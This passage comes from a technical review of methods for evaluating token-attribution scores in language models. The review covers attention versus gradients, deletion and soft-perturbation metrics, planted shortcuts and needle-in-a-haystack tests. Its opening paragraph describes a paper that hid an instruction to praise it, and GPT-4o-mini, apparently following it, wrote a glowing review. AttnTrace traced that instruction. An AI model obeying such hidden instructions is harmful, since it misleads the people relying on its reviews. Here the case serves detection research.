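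Attention weights are available only for models whose internals are open. For other models, Wang and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in. In one case, GPT-4o-mini had written a glowing review of an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. In 36 seconds, AttnTrace ranked the segment containing the instruction first. This ranking shows which text Llama attended to when it processed the paper together with the review, which may differ from the text that influenced GPT-4o-mini. The two models probably respond alike to a blunt command addressed to any language model, but a subtler influence might affect only one of them.

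## Does agreement between measures validate them?

Researchers often defend a new importance score by showing that it correlates with an established one. *PIS* (2025), a method for shortening prompts, argues that a token's significance correlates closely with its attention score. Abnar and Zuidema supported attention rollout by showing that its scores correlate with the effects of removing tokens. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, call this practice "agreement as evaluation".

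The argument needs three premises:

1. The established measure is faithful.
2. The two scores could have disagreed.
3. The two scores are unlikely to share an error.

### The 2019 dispute over attention

The weakness of this argument became clear in a dispute about small text classifiers. Most of these classifiers used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these lists, and the model predicted a label from the average.

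Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other importance scores. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across the datasets tested, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually correlated more strongly with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

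They also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found very different ones. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, very different weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words determine that prediction.

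Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest. In one type of classifier, neither removing the highest weight nor removing a randomly chosen one changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. They then removed weights in different orders until the decision changed. Removing the highest attention weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradients often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the texts. In models without that mixing, the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

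Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected their argument from altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for alternatives separately for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce those alternatives. Even if another set of weights gives the same prediction, the original set may still be a valid explanation.

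Their experiments partly supported both sides. On one news dataset, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model barely depends on the weights there, so altering them reveals little. They also succeeded in training complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words, although these alternatives were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

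Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful, and the alternative weights mostly lacked it. But a word can be useful to the second classifier even if the first one didn't rely on it.

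Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights can't replace scores based on gradients or token removal in these classifiers, and that different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the existence of these alternatives doesn't make the original weights irrelevant.

Later work on large language models supports the same conclusion. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. However, an average over heads can hide a difference in a few of them. AT2, described in the previous section, predicted removal effects well by learning which heads to rely on.

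### Is the reference faithful?

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness in a way that excludes both gradient methods and removal methods. It excludes removal methods because they give the model altered inputs unlike those it was trained on. This definition may be too strict for a researcher who only wants to know what happens when a particular sentence is deleted, but it shows that researchers need to justify the measure they choose as a reference.

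If the established measures are all faithful to the same thing, they should agree with one another. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other methods on five datasets, using a recurrent classifier and DistilBERT, a small transformer. The table shows the range of average τ values across the datasets. LIME fits a simple formula to randomly masked versions of a text, as ContextCite does. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on a text with its activity on a baseline input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values.

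| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | Recurrent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which builds on it | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which builds on it | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.26 |

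On DistilBERT, methods agree even moderately only if they share most of their calculation. A new score could therefore pass or fail depending on which existing method its inventors compared it with. Agreement was better on the recurrent classifier, which suggests that the match Jain and Wallace found between gradients and leave-one-out scores may not carry over to transformers.

A fairly good reference would not be enough either, because correlation does not pass reliably from one pair of rankings to the next. Suppose a correct ranking exists, the reference has a Spearman correlation of a with it, and the new score has a correlation of b with the reference. The new score's correlation with the correct ranking can then be as low as

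ab − √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

If a and b are both 0.7, the minimum is −0.02, so the new score could be unrelated to the correct ranking. If both are 0.9, it is 0.62.

The measure used as the reference can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they received in ten copies of a model, each with a little random noise added to its weights. The average correlation between the copies' rankings was 0.64. The paper calls its evidence on attention preliminary, and the noise may also have changed which tokens the copies relied on. Still, a measure that correlates with attention in one copy might not correlate with it in another.

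### Could the scores have disagreed?

Some agreement follows from how researchers define the scores. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports that attention and saliency scores behave very similarly and concludes that attention can approximate saliency. But its saliency score is the attention weight multiplied by a gradient, so a token with almost no attention will usually get a low score on both. The comparison supports using attention to approximate this particular saliency score with less compute, but it is not independent evidence that either score is faithful.

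Agreement can also follow from a simple model. Jain and Wallace tested a version of their classifier that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its output depends on the sum

Σ α(t) × (what word t contributes on its own)

The attention weight α(t) directly scales each word's contribution, and the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Attention measures part of a word's influence in this model, but this doesn't justify trusting it in a transformer, where every position also holds information from other tokens.

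### Could they share an error?

Two scores can agree because both are wrong in the same way. Raw attention often gives a large share to the first token because that token is an attention sink, and Liu and colleagues found that integrated gradients can also put much of their weight on the first few tokens. When a fact appears twice in the source text, leave-one-out scores and gradients may both miss the fact's importance.

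Agreement between methods depends heavily on shared design in a related problem, tracing a model's behaviour to examples in its training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods from four families. Methods in the same family agreed closely, but methods from different families were not reliable substitutes for each other.

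Agreement between models has the same limitation. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) scored the tokens of 100 documents with 16 models. On average, a model's attention scores correlated at 0.86 with the consensus of the other models, compared with 0.66 to 0.78 for three gradient-based scores. Attention scores are thus more reproducible, but that doesn't make them more faithful, since the models could all attend to the same uninformative tokens.

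*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree. This may be convenient for users, but when developers train for agreement, that agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

### When a high correlation misses the important token

Suppose the source text is "The capital is Berlin", each word is one token, and tests have shown that the model's answer depends only on "Berlin". Three made-up scores divide the importance among the four words as follows.

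| Token | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| capital | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Berlin | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Spearman correlation with A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Kendall's τ with A | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Score B correlates well with A but gives "Berlin" only 5% of the importance. Score C agrees with A about "Berlin" but correlates poorly with A because it ranks the three unimportant tokens differently.

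The problem gets worse in long prompts. If two scores rank 100 tokens in the same order, except that one puts the crucial token first and the other puts it last, their Spearman correlation is still 0.94.

Neely and colleagues show a real case of the opposite. For one film-review sentence, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, and almost all the methods marked "technically" as important, yet the average τ between them was only 0.01. Comparing just the top few tokens would reduce the noise from unimportant ones, but it requires choosing how many tokens to include.

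### Words that people highlight

Neely and colleagues recommend that people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. *DMDIntel* (2026) tests its new score similarly, by checking whether words such as "trash" and "unable" rank near the top for a negative sentence. These tests measure plausibility, because people choose which words should matter and the model may have used different ones.

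*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared people's highlights with several scores and with lists of important words that the models wrote. One example pairs "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with "There are ten children playing". People marked "Five" and "ten" as the words that show the contradiction, while Llama-3-8B listed "children" and "playing".

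The next table gives the overlap for Llama-3-8B as an F1 score out of 100, with each method choosing as many words as people did. The tasks are to compare two sentences (e-SNLI), check claims against evidence (FEVER) and identify medical occupations (MedicalBios).

| Source of the words | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Attention | 28.7 | 33.9 | 26.5 |
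| Gradient | 41.4 | 34.3 | 39.7 |
| Gradient times input | 44.6 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| The model's own list | 43.1 | 28.8 | 60.0 |

When a score matches people's highlights poorly, as every method's did on FEVER, the fault can lie in the model rather than the score. The open models tested, including this one, were close to guessing on both FEVER and e-SNLI before further training, and a faithful score shouldn't highlight relevant words that the model isn't using. Over ten rounds of further training on FEVER, the overlap between gradient times input and people's highlights rose with accuracy in all three models, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97.

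On MedicalBios, the words Llama-3-8B listed to explain its own predictions matched people's choices best. But when Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words to see whether the predictions changed, they found the models' own explanations less faithful overall than the attention and gradient scores.

### The model's own account

Asking a model which parts of its prompt it used takes almost no effort. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation doesn't necessarily depend on the process that produced the answer.

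Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied this in the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They asked three language models to score the importance of fields and tokens in the records, and to suggest changes that would reverse the decision. Across ten datasets, these explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and matched poorly with evidence of which changes actually reversed decisions.

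Explanation methods that test the model from outside were significantly more trustworthy but took too many resources for routine use. Teofili and colleagues therefore built Ellmer, which uses the model's own explanation to guide where such a method searches. It achieved comparable quality with as little as a tenth of the resources. A model's explanation can evidently be a useful first guess even when it is too unreliable to validate a score.

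*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which document in its prompt would change its answer most if removed, then checked by removing each document in turn (leave-one-out). The model picked the correct document for 26% of 200 questions. Random guessing among four documents would be right 25% of the time, so whether the model did better than chance depends on how many documents there were. Leave-one-out is also unreliable for identifying a single most important document when several contain the same evidence.

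Other researchers use importance scores to judge explanations. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the tokens that influenced a model's decision with those that influenced its explanation, and notes that a model can do well on other consistency tests even when the two sets of tokens differ. This comparison is a reasonable check on an explanation if the importance scores are already trustworthy, but it would be circular to then use the explanations to validate the scores.

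### What agreement and disagreement allow one to infer

Agreement can justify replacing a score with one that takes less compute, provided that the original score measures what the user wants and the comparison used models and prompts similar to the user's. AttriBoT, for example, uses a small model to approximate a large model's leave-one-out scores. Agreement is stronger evidence that a score is valid when the two methods have different known weaknesses, and very weak evidence when one is a variant of the other.

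In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve the conflicts. If two methods meant to estimate the same number disagree, at least one of them must be inaccurate. The low correlations between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on DistilBERT suggest that at least one approximates Shapley values poorly on that model.

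Two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different things. Their disagreement can still be informative about the model. When a token's gradient is close to zero but replacing the token changes the answer, the mismatch reveals saturation, which is useful to know when deciding whether to trust the answer after an edit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore goes a little too far in claiming that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the way they alter the input.

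Neither agreement nor disagreement between two scores shows which is better. *Order in the Court* (Neely, 2021) makes one exception, for cases where the correct ranking is already known, because rank correlation can then be an objective test.

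## Tests against the model's behaviour and against known answers

Researchers can also test importance scores against the model's behaviour or against known answers. In the first kind of test, they alter the prompt based on the scores and check whether the output changes as much as the scores predict. The linear datamodeling score is an example. In the second kind, they use prompts for which they already know which tokens matter.

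### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Let X be the full prompt, y the model's original output, and R the set of tokens that a method scores highest. The two most common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020:

comprehensiveness = p(y | X) − p(y | X without R)

sufficiency = p(y | X) − p(y | R alone)

If R contains the tokens that matter, deleting R should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only R should lower it little. Good scores therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers subtract sufficiency from 1 so that higher is better for both.

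A deletion curve shows what happens as a tester deletes the tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score. If pₖ is the probability of y after k of the n tokens are gone, the area under the curve is

area = (1/n) × [ p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2 ]

A small area means the probability fell early. An insertion curve instead starts from an empty prompt and adds the top tokens first.

Suppose a model reads the five-token prompt "Paris is the capital of" and gives "France" a probability of 0.90. The next table uses invented probabilities to compare two rankings of the tokens.

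| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Paris, capital, of, is, the | the, Paris, capital, is, of |
| Probability after deleting 1 token | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| After 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| After 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| After 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability from the top 2 tokens alone | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top 2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Sufficiency of the top 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
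| Area under the deletion curve | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Ranking B puts the nearly useless "the" first. Its comprehensiveness is still almost as good as A's, because both rankings have "Paris" in their top two words and deleting that word alone ruins the answer. Sufficiency and the deletion curve clearly distinguish the two rankings.

These results depend on how many tokens R contains, so researchers usually average over several sizes. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set R to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also rescale each result by the fall in probability when the whole input is zeroed, which makes results easier to compare across models and tasks.

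### The objection that the altered text is unnatural

When the prompt is cut to "Paris capital" and the probability of "France" falls to 0.40, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may handle broken text badly. Zhao and Aletras argue that a model is unlikely to process such fragments the same way as the full text, so its output on them may mislead us about how it produced the original answer.

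To avoid testing a model on altered inputs unlike those it was trained on, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 a method called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). A tester masks the top-scoring inputs throughout the training data, trains a new model on the result, and measures how much accuracy falls. However, the new model can learn to use clues that the original ignored. If a fact appears twice and the original model used only the first copy, the new model can learn to use the second, so accuracy stays high even though the scores were right. Retraining a large language model for every scoring method also takes far too much compute.

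Another reply is to train the model from the start on text with missing tokens, as Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed in 2021. Researchers can use one such model to test every method. However, the results apply to that model and may not hold for one trained in the usual way.

The objection is weaker when whole sentences or passages are deleted, since the remaining text often reads normally. It doesn't apply if the goal is to measure the effect of deleting text.

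### The objection that the tests favour removal-based scores

A score that measures the effect of removing tokens has an advantage in a test that removes tokens. Value Zeroing, for example, zeroes one token at a time and measures how much the model's internal representations change. Huang and Chan (2026) say in *Grad-ELLM* that it should in theory be the upper bound in a deletion test based on probabilities.

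That claim is too strong when a fact appears twice. Both copies get low scores, as they do with leave-one-out, so the tester deletes them late and the model keeps giving the same answer for most of the test. A method that ranked both copies first would do better.

Huang and Chan measured how often deletions changed the predicted label, on two sets of film reviews and one of yes/no questions. Value Zeroing scored highest with a Llama model (0.286, against 0.276 for raw attention), while raw attention scored highest with a Mistral model (0.302, against 0.283 for Value Zeroing).

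A good result in a deletion test shows that a removal-based score predicts the effects of removing tokens, which may be exactly what the user wants. It isn't evidence of how the output responds to small changes. Good results in ablation tests are more informative for the Jacobian Scopes, because computing a gradient doesn't involve removing anything.

### Soft perturbation, and why larger scores can win

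Zhao and Aletras tried to reduce both the unnatural text and the dependence on the size of R by removing tokens partially. Suppose each token has a score s between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, they keep each number in the token's embedding with probability s and set it to zero otherwise. To test comprehensiveness, they use 1 − s instead, so a high score means more removal. For text generation, later work measures the change in the next-token distribution with the Hellinger distance:

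H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√P(t) − √Q(t))² )

The two measures are then

Soft-NS = max( 0, 1 − H(original, kept) / H(original, blank) )

Soft-NC = H(original, removed) / H(original, blank)

Here "kept" and "removed" are the predictions from the two altered prompts, and "blank" is the prediction from an input of zeros. Higher is better for both.

Nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary text, so Zhao and Aletras checked how often each measure rated a real method above random scores. On four classification datasets, soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better, but three of the four figures are below one half. Ties may partly explain the low figures, because the formulas treat any rise in the probability of the original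 label as no change, and a tie counts as a failure.

Huang and Chan identified a more basic problem with the soft measures. (The earlier warning about HETA's tests comes from the same paper, cited here under its original title.) A useless method could give every token a score of 0.9. The sufficiency test would then keep 90% of the prompt, so the output would hardly change, and the comprehensiveness test would remove 90%, so the output would change a lot. The method could do well on both tests without distinguishing between any two tokens.

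The effect on sufficiency was large in their results for IMDB film reviews with Llama.

| Scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Gradient alone | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
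| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores kept the most words and beat every established method on Soft-NS. They gained no such advantage on Soft-NC.

The correction, called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raises all of a method's scores to a power α. The tester chooses α for each text so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09 keep 30% of five tokens on average. With α = ½ they become 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which keep 52%. The ranking stays the same. The tester repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and computes the area under the resulting curve, so every method is tested with the same expected amount of text.

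### Rankings after the correction

Grad-ELLM, the scoring method that Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, combines attention with gradients. For one layer, token i's score is

score(i) = max( 0, Σ w_c × λᵢ × v_ic )

The sum runs over the numbers v_ic in the token's value vector. The weight w_c is the rate at which the target logit changes with the corresponding number in the attention layer's output. λᵢ measures how well the token's key matches the current query. Grad-ELLM rescales these matches to run from 0 to 1 instead of using softmax, which would give almost all of the total to a few tokens. It then adds up the scores from several layers. Grad-ELLM takes 0.32 seconds to score a film review, compared with 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing.

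The next table gives average results for Llama models. Higher is better in every column. The first four columns cover five datasets and the last covers three.

| Scores | π-Soft-NS, 8B | π-Soft-NC, 8B | π-Soft-NS, 70B | π-Soft-NS, attention held fixed | Deletion, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.619 | 0.569 | 0.276 |
| Gradient alone | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.603 | 0.575 | 0.246 |
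| Gradient times input | 0.329 | 0.974 | 0.595 | 0.582 | 0.265 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.571 | 0.245 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.593 | 0.574 | 0.286 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.593 | 0.566 | 0.269 |
| Random | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.510 | 0.482 | 0.231 |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Grad-ELLM comes first on both corrected measures and random scores come second, ahead of all the established methods. With Mistral, random scores come first on π-Soft-NC, at 0.548 against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's attention design makes it depend on many tokens at once. That can't be the whole explanation, since random scores also beat the established methods with Llama. If random scores beat integrated gradients on a measure, that measure probably doesn't capture faithfulness, even after the correction.

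Part of the problem seems to be that zeroing some embeddings also changes how the model distributes its attention over the rest. When Huang and Chan stored the attention weights from the original prompt and reused them for the altered prompts, random scores fell to last place on π-Soft-NS for both models, and Grad-ELLM lost its lead on that measure. This version of the test measures only part of a token's influence, because it excludes any effect the token has by directing attention elsewhere.

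The rankings also change from one model to another. Raw attention is near the bottom for the smaller Llama model, but for the 70-billion-parameter one it is at the top on π-Soft-NS and close behind Grad-ELLM on π-Soft-NC (0.416 against 0.420). Grad-ELLM had a further advantage because its inventors chose how many layers to add up for each dataset and model using the same measures that they then reported.

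### Attention, gradients and occlusion side by side

*Noiser* covers more model families. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, compared nine existing methods with their own on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their method works as follows:

1. Add random noise to one token's embedding and use binary search to find the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged.
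2. Repeat this for every token and take the smallest of these amounts.
3. Add that amount of noise to each token separately. A token's score is the resulting fall in the prediction's probability.

The small, equal amount of noise is meant to keep the altered prompts close to text the model can handle. The next table gives averages over the six models. Each value in the three middle columns is the logarithm of the ratio of the method's Soft-NS to that of random scores, plus the same for Soft-NC, so zero means no better than random overall. In Known, the model completes short factual sentences. LongRA tests whether it can connect two related words across a distracting sentence, and in WikiBio it continues Wikipedia text.

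| Scores | Known | LongRA | WikiBio | Judge recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 31% |
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% |

Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the change, does best of the older methods on two of the three datasets. Gradients come next and attention is last. The LongRA averages need some caution because eight of the nine older methods have identical results, to four decimal places, for two Gemma models. This looks like a copying error.

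Noiser wins by a wide margin on Soft-NC, but that measure doesn't correct for how much text each method keeps or removes. On Known, Noiser averages 1.50 on Soft-NC against occlusion's 0.19, but only 0.31 against 0.27 on Soft-NS. Noiser may find more of the important tokens, or it may just assign larger scores and so remove more text, and the published comparison can't show which. The test also resembles Noiser itself, since both disturb embeddings and observe the output.

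The last column comes from a different test on Known. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave the top-scoring half of the words to a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, and had it predict the missing word. Occlusion did better than Noiser on this test. The test measures whether the words are informative to another model, which is closer to plausibility. Llama could predict "basketball" from "LeBron James" even if the tested model had relied on "sport".

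### Planted shortcuts

A known answer avoids many of these problems. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* obtains one by training a classifier to rely on specific tokens. (A planted backdoor trigger can serve the same purpose.) The researchers took film reviews and Wikipedia comments, inserted artificial tokens that determined the label, and added these examples to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

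- **Single token.** One special token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** Those tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new examples that all contained a shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50% on the same examples, so the other words did not help to classify them.

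This gives a correct answer to test against. Precision is the share of shortcut tokens among the top k scores, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list of scores one has to go to find all the shortcut tokens. If the tokens of a two-token shortcut rank 1st and 7th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or whether the gradient was of the logit or the probability, could change the results significantly. In an ordinary review, the token "eastwood" scored highest under one method and lowest under two others.

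The main limitation is that the models were small classifiers and the shortcuts were strong, artificial signals. A method able to find a single token that determines the label may miss weaker evidence spread over a paragraph.

### The needle test for long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, designed a test for generative models. It adapts the needle-in-a-haystack test, which measures whether a model can find one fact in a long text. Each prompt has four parts:

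- a system prompt telling the model to answer briefly from the document
- a long passage of irrelevant text
- a secret message within that passage, such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'"
- a question asking for the password.

Hagazin is an invented place, so the model can't know the password from training. Zhang and colleagues first check that the model answers correctly, then score every prompt token for its effect on the answer. They scale the scores to sum to one and compute

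Hit Ratio = total score on the system prompt, secret message and question

They place the message at depths from 10% to 90% of the text and average the results.

The test covers seven existing methods. Four appeared in earlier sections: the gradient norm, gradient times input, attention rollout and AT2. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from random subsets of tokens. TDD uses the model's output matrix to convert internal lists into token predictions and tracks how those predictions change. AtMan alters the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output.

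The next table gives the Hit Ratio in percent for Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues plotted rollout's results for Llama-2-7B but left that method out of their comparison across models. The last row is their own method, described below.

| Scores | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
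| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TDD | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| AtMan | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The existing methods put about 80% to 90% of the importance on irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens, and at least 94% at 10,000 tokens. The results were similar for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In an example scored by AT2, much of the misplaced importance fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to distinguish tokens that attract attention from tokens that affect the answer.

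Much of the decline with length follows from how the Hit Ratio works, although the errors are real. The relevant parts have about 72 tokens at every length, while the irrelevant text keeps growing. If a method gives each relevant token ten times the score of each irrelevant one, its Hit Ratio is 44% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 7% in one of 10,000, even though it separates the two groups equally well in both. In the actual results, AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times at 10,000, so by that measure it improved with length. The gradient norm did badly at both lengths, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.6.

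The Hit Ratio can also be too high, because it counts any importance assigned to the system prompt or the question as correct. A method that assigned all the importance to the first token, a common attention sink, would score 100% without finding the password.

Finally, the test assumes that the irrelevant text has no effect on the answer. Niu and colleagues found that even random tokens in the context slightly change a model's predictions, and thousands of them could have a noticeable combined effect. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by deleting the irrelevant text and measuring the change in the probability of "Yin".

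### Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their own method from a variation on the test. They placed three contradictory messages in one prompt, giving the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and the model favoured the first. They then increased the attention logits, the values that go into softmax, for the tokens of the second message. This raised the probability of "Vin" from about 14% to about 40%, above that of "Yin".

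Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) searches for such adjustments automatically:

1. Give every prompt token j a bias αⱼ, starting from a random value. All heads and layers share the same bias.
2. Add αⱼ to the attention logit whenever any position attends to token j, then apply softmax as usual.
3. Run the model and compute the loss, −log p(answer) + λ × Σ σ(αⱼ), where σ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1.
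4. Change the biases slightly to lower the loss, and repeat for 50 to 200 steps or until the answer's probability settles.
5. Use the final biases, scaled to sum to one, as the importance scores.

The first term in the loss raises the bias of tokens that support the answer, and the second lowers the bias of all other tokens. The strength of the second term is set by λ, which is between 0.1 and 1. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so ABO uses about as much compute as integrated gradients.

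ABO had the highest Hit Ratio for all three models and at every length, and also when the secret had several tokens. For Mistral, it still put 55% of the importance on irrelevant text in the easiest case and 85% in the hardest. ABO also penalises unneeded tokens, which helps it on this measure because the Hit Ratio falls whenever many irrelevant tokens have small scores.

A second test avoids that problem by using only the ranking. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from a question-answering benchmark, then measured accuracy. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

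| Scores | Half the tokens deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

This is better evidence for ABO. It also suggests that the Hit Ratio understates how well the older methods work, since the gradient norm still helped a great deal in choosing which half of the tokens to keep.

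In ABO, however, subtracting the same amount from every bias leaves the softmax weights unchanged but makes the penalty smaller. The loss therefore has no minimum, so the scores depend on the random starting values and on when the search stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

It is also unclear whether ABO measures use. It finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more. A model might answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge with a probability of 0.8, and extra attention to "Berlin" in the source text could still raise that probability. The token would then get a high score even though the answer did not depend on it.

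Zhang and colleagues also report that adjusting attention corrected 45 of 50 cases in which a model had misread a mathematics problem. This result shows that adjusting attention logits is a useful way to change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't test ABO's scores, because the researchers chose the tokens by hand.

### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. If scores explain what a model has learned, they should change when its weights are replaced with random numbers. The researchers tested this on image classifiers, randomizing one layer after another, starting from the output. Plain gradients passed the check, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same pictures afterwards. Those pictures looked convincing because they mostly traced the edges in the image.

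Failing the randomisation check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak support, because scores can depend on the weights and still be wrong. For language models, the check would help find biases that come from the architecture. For example, attention rollout's bias towards early tokens should remain after the weights are randomised.

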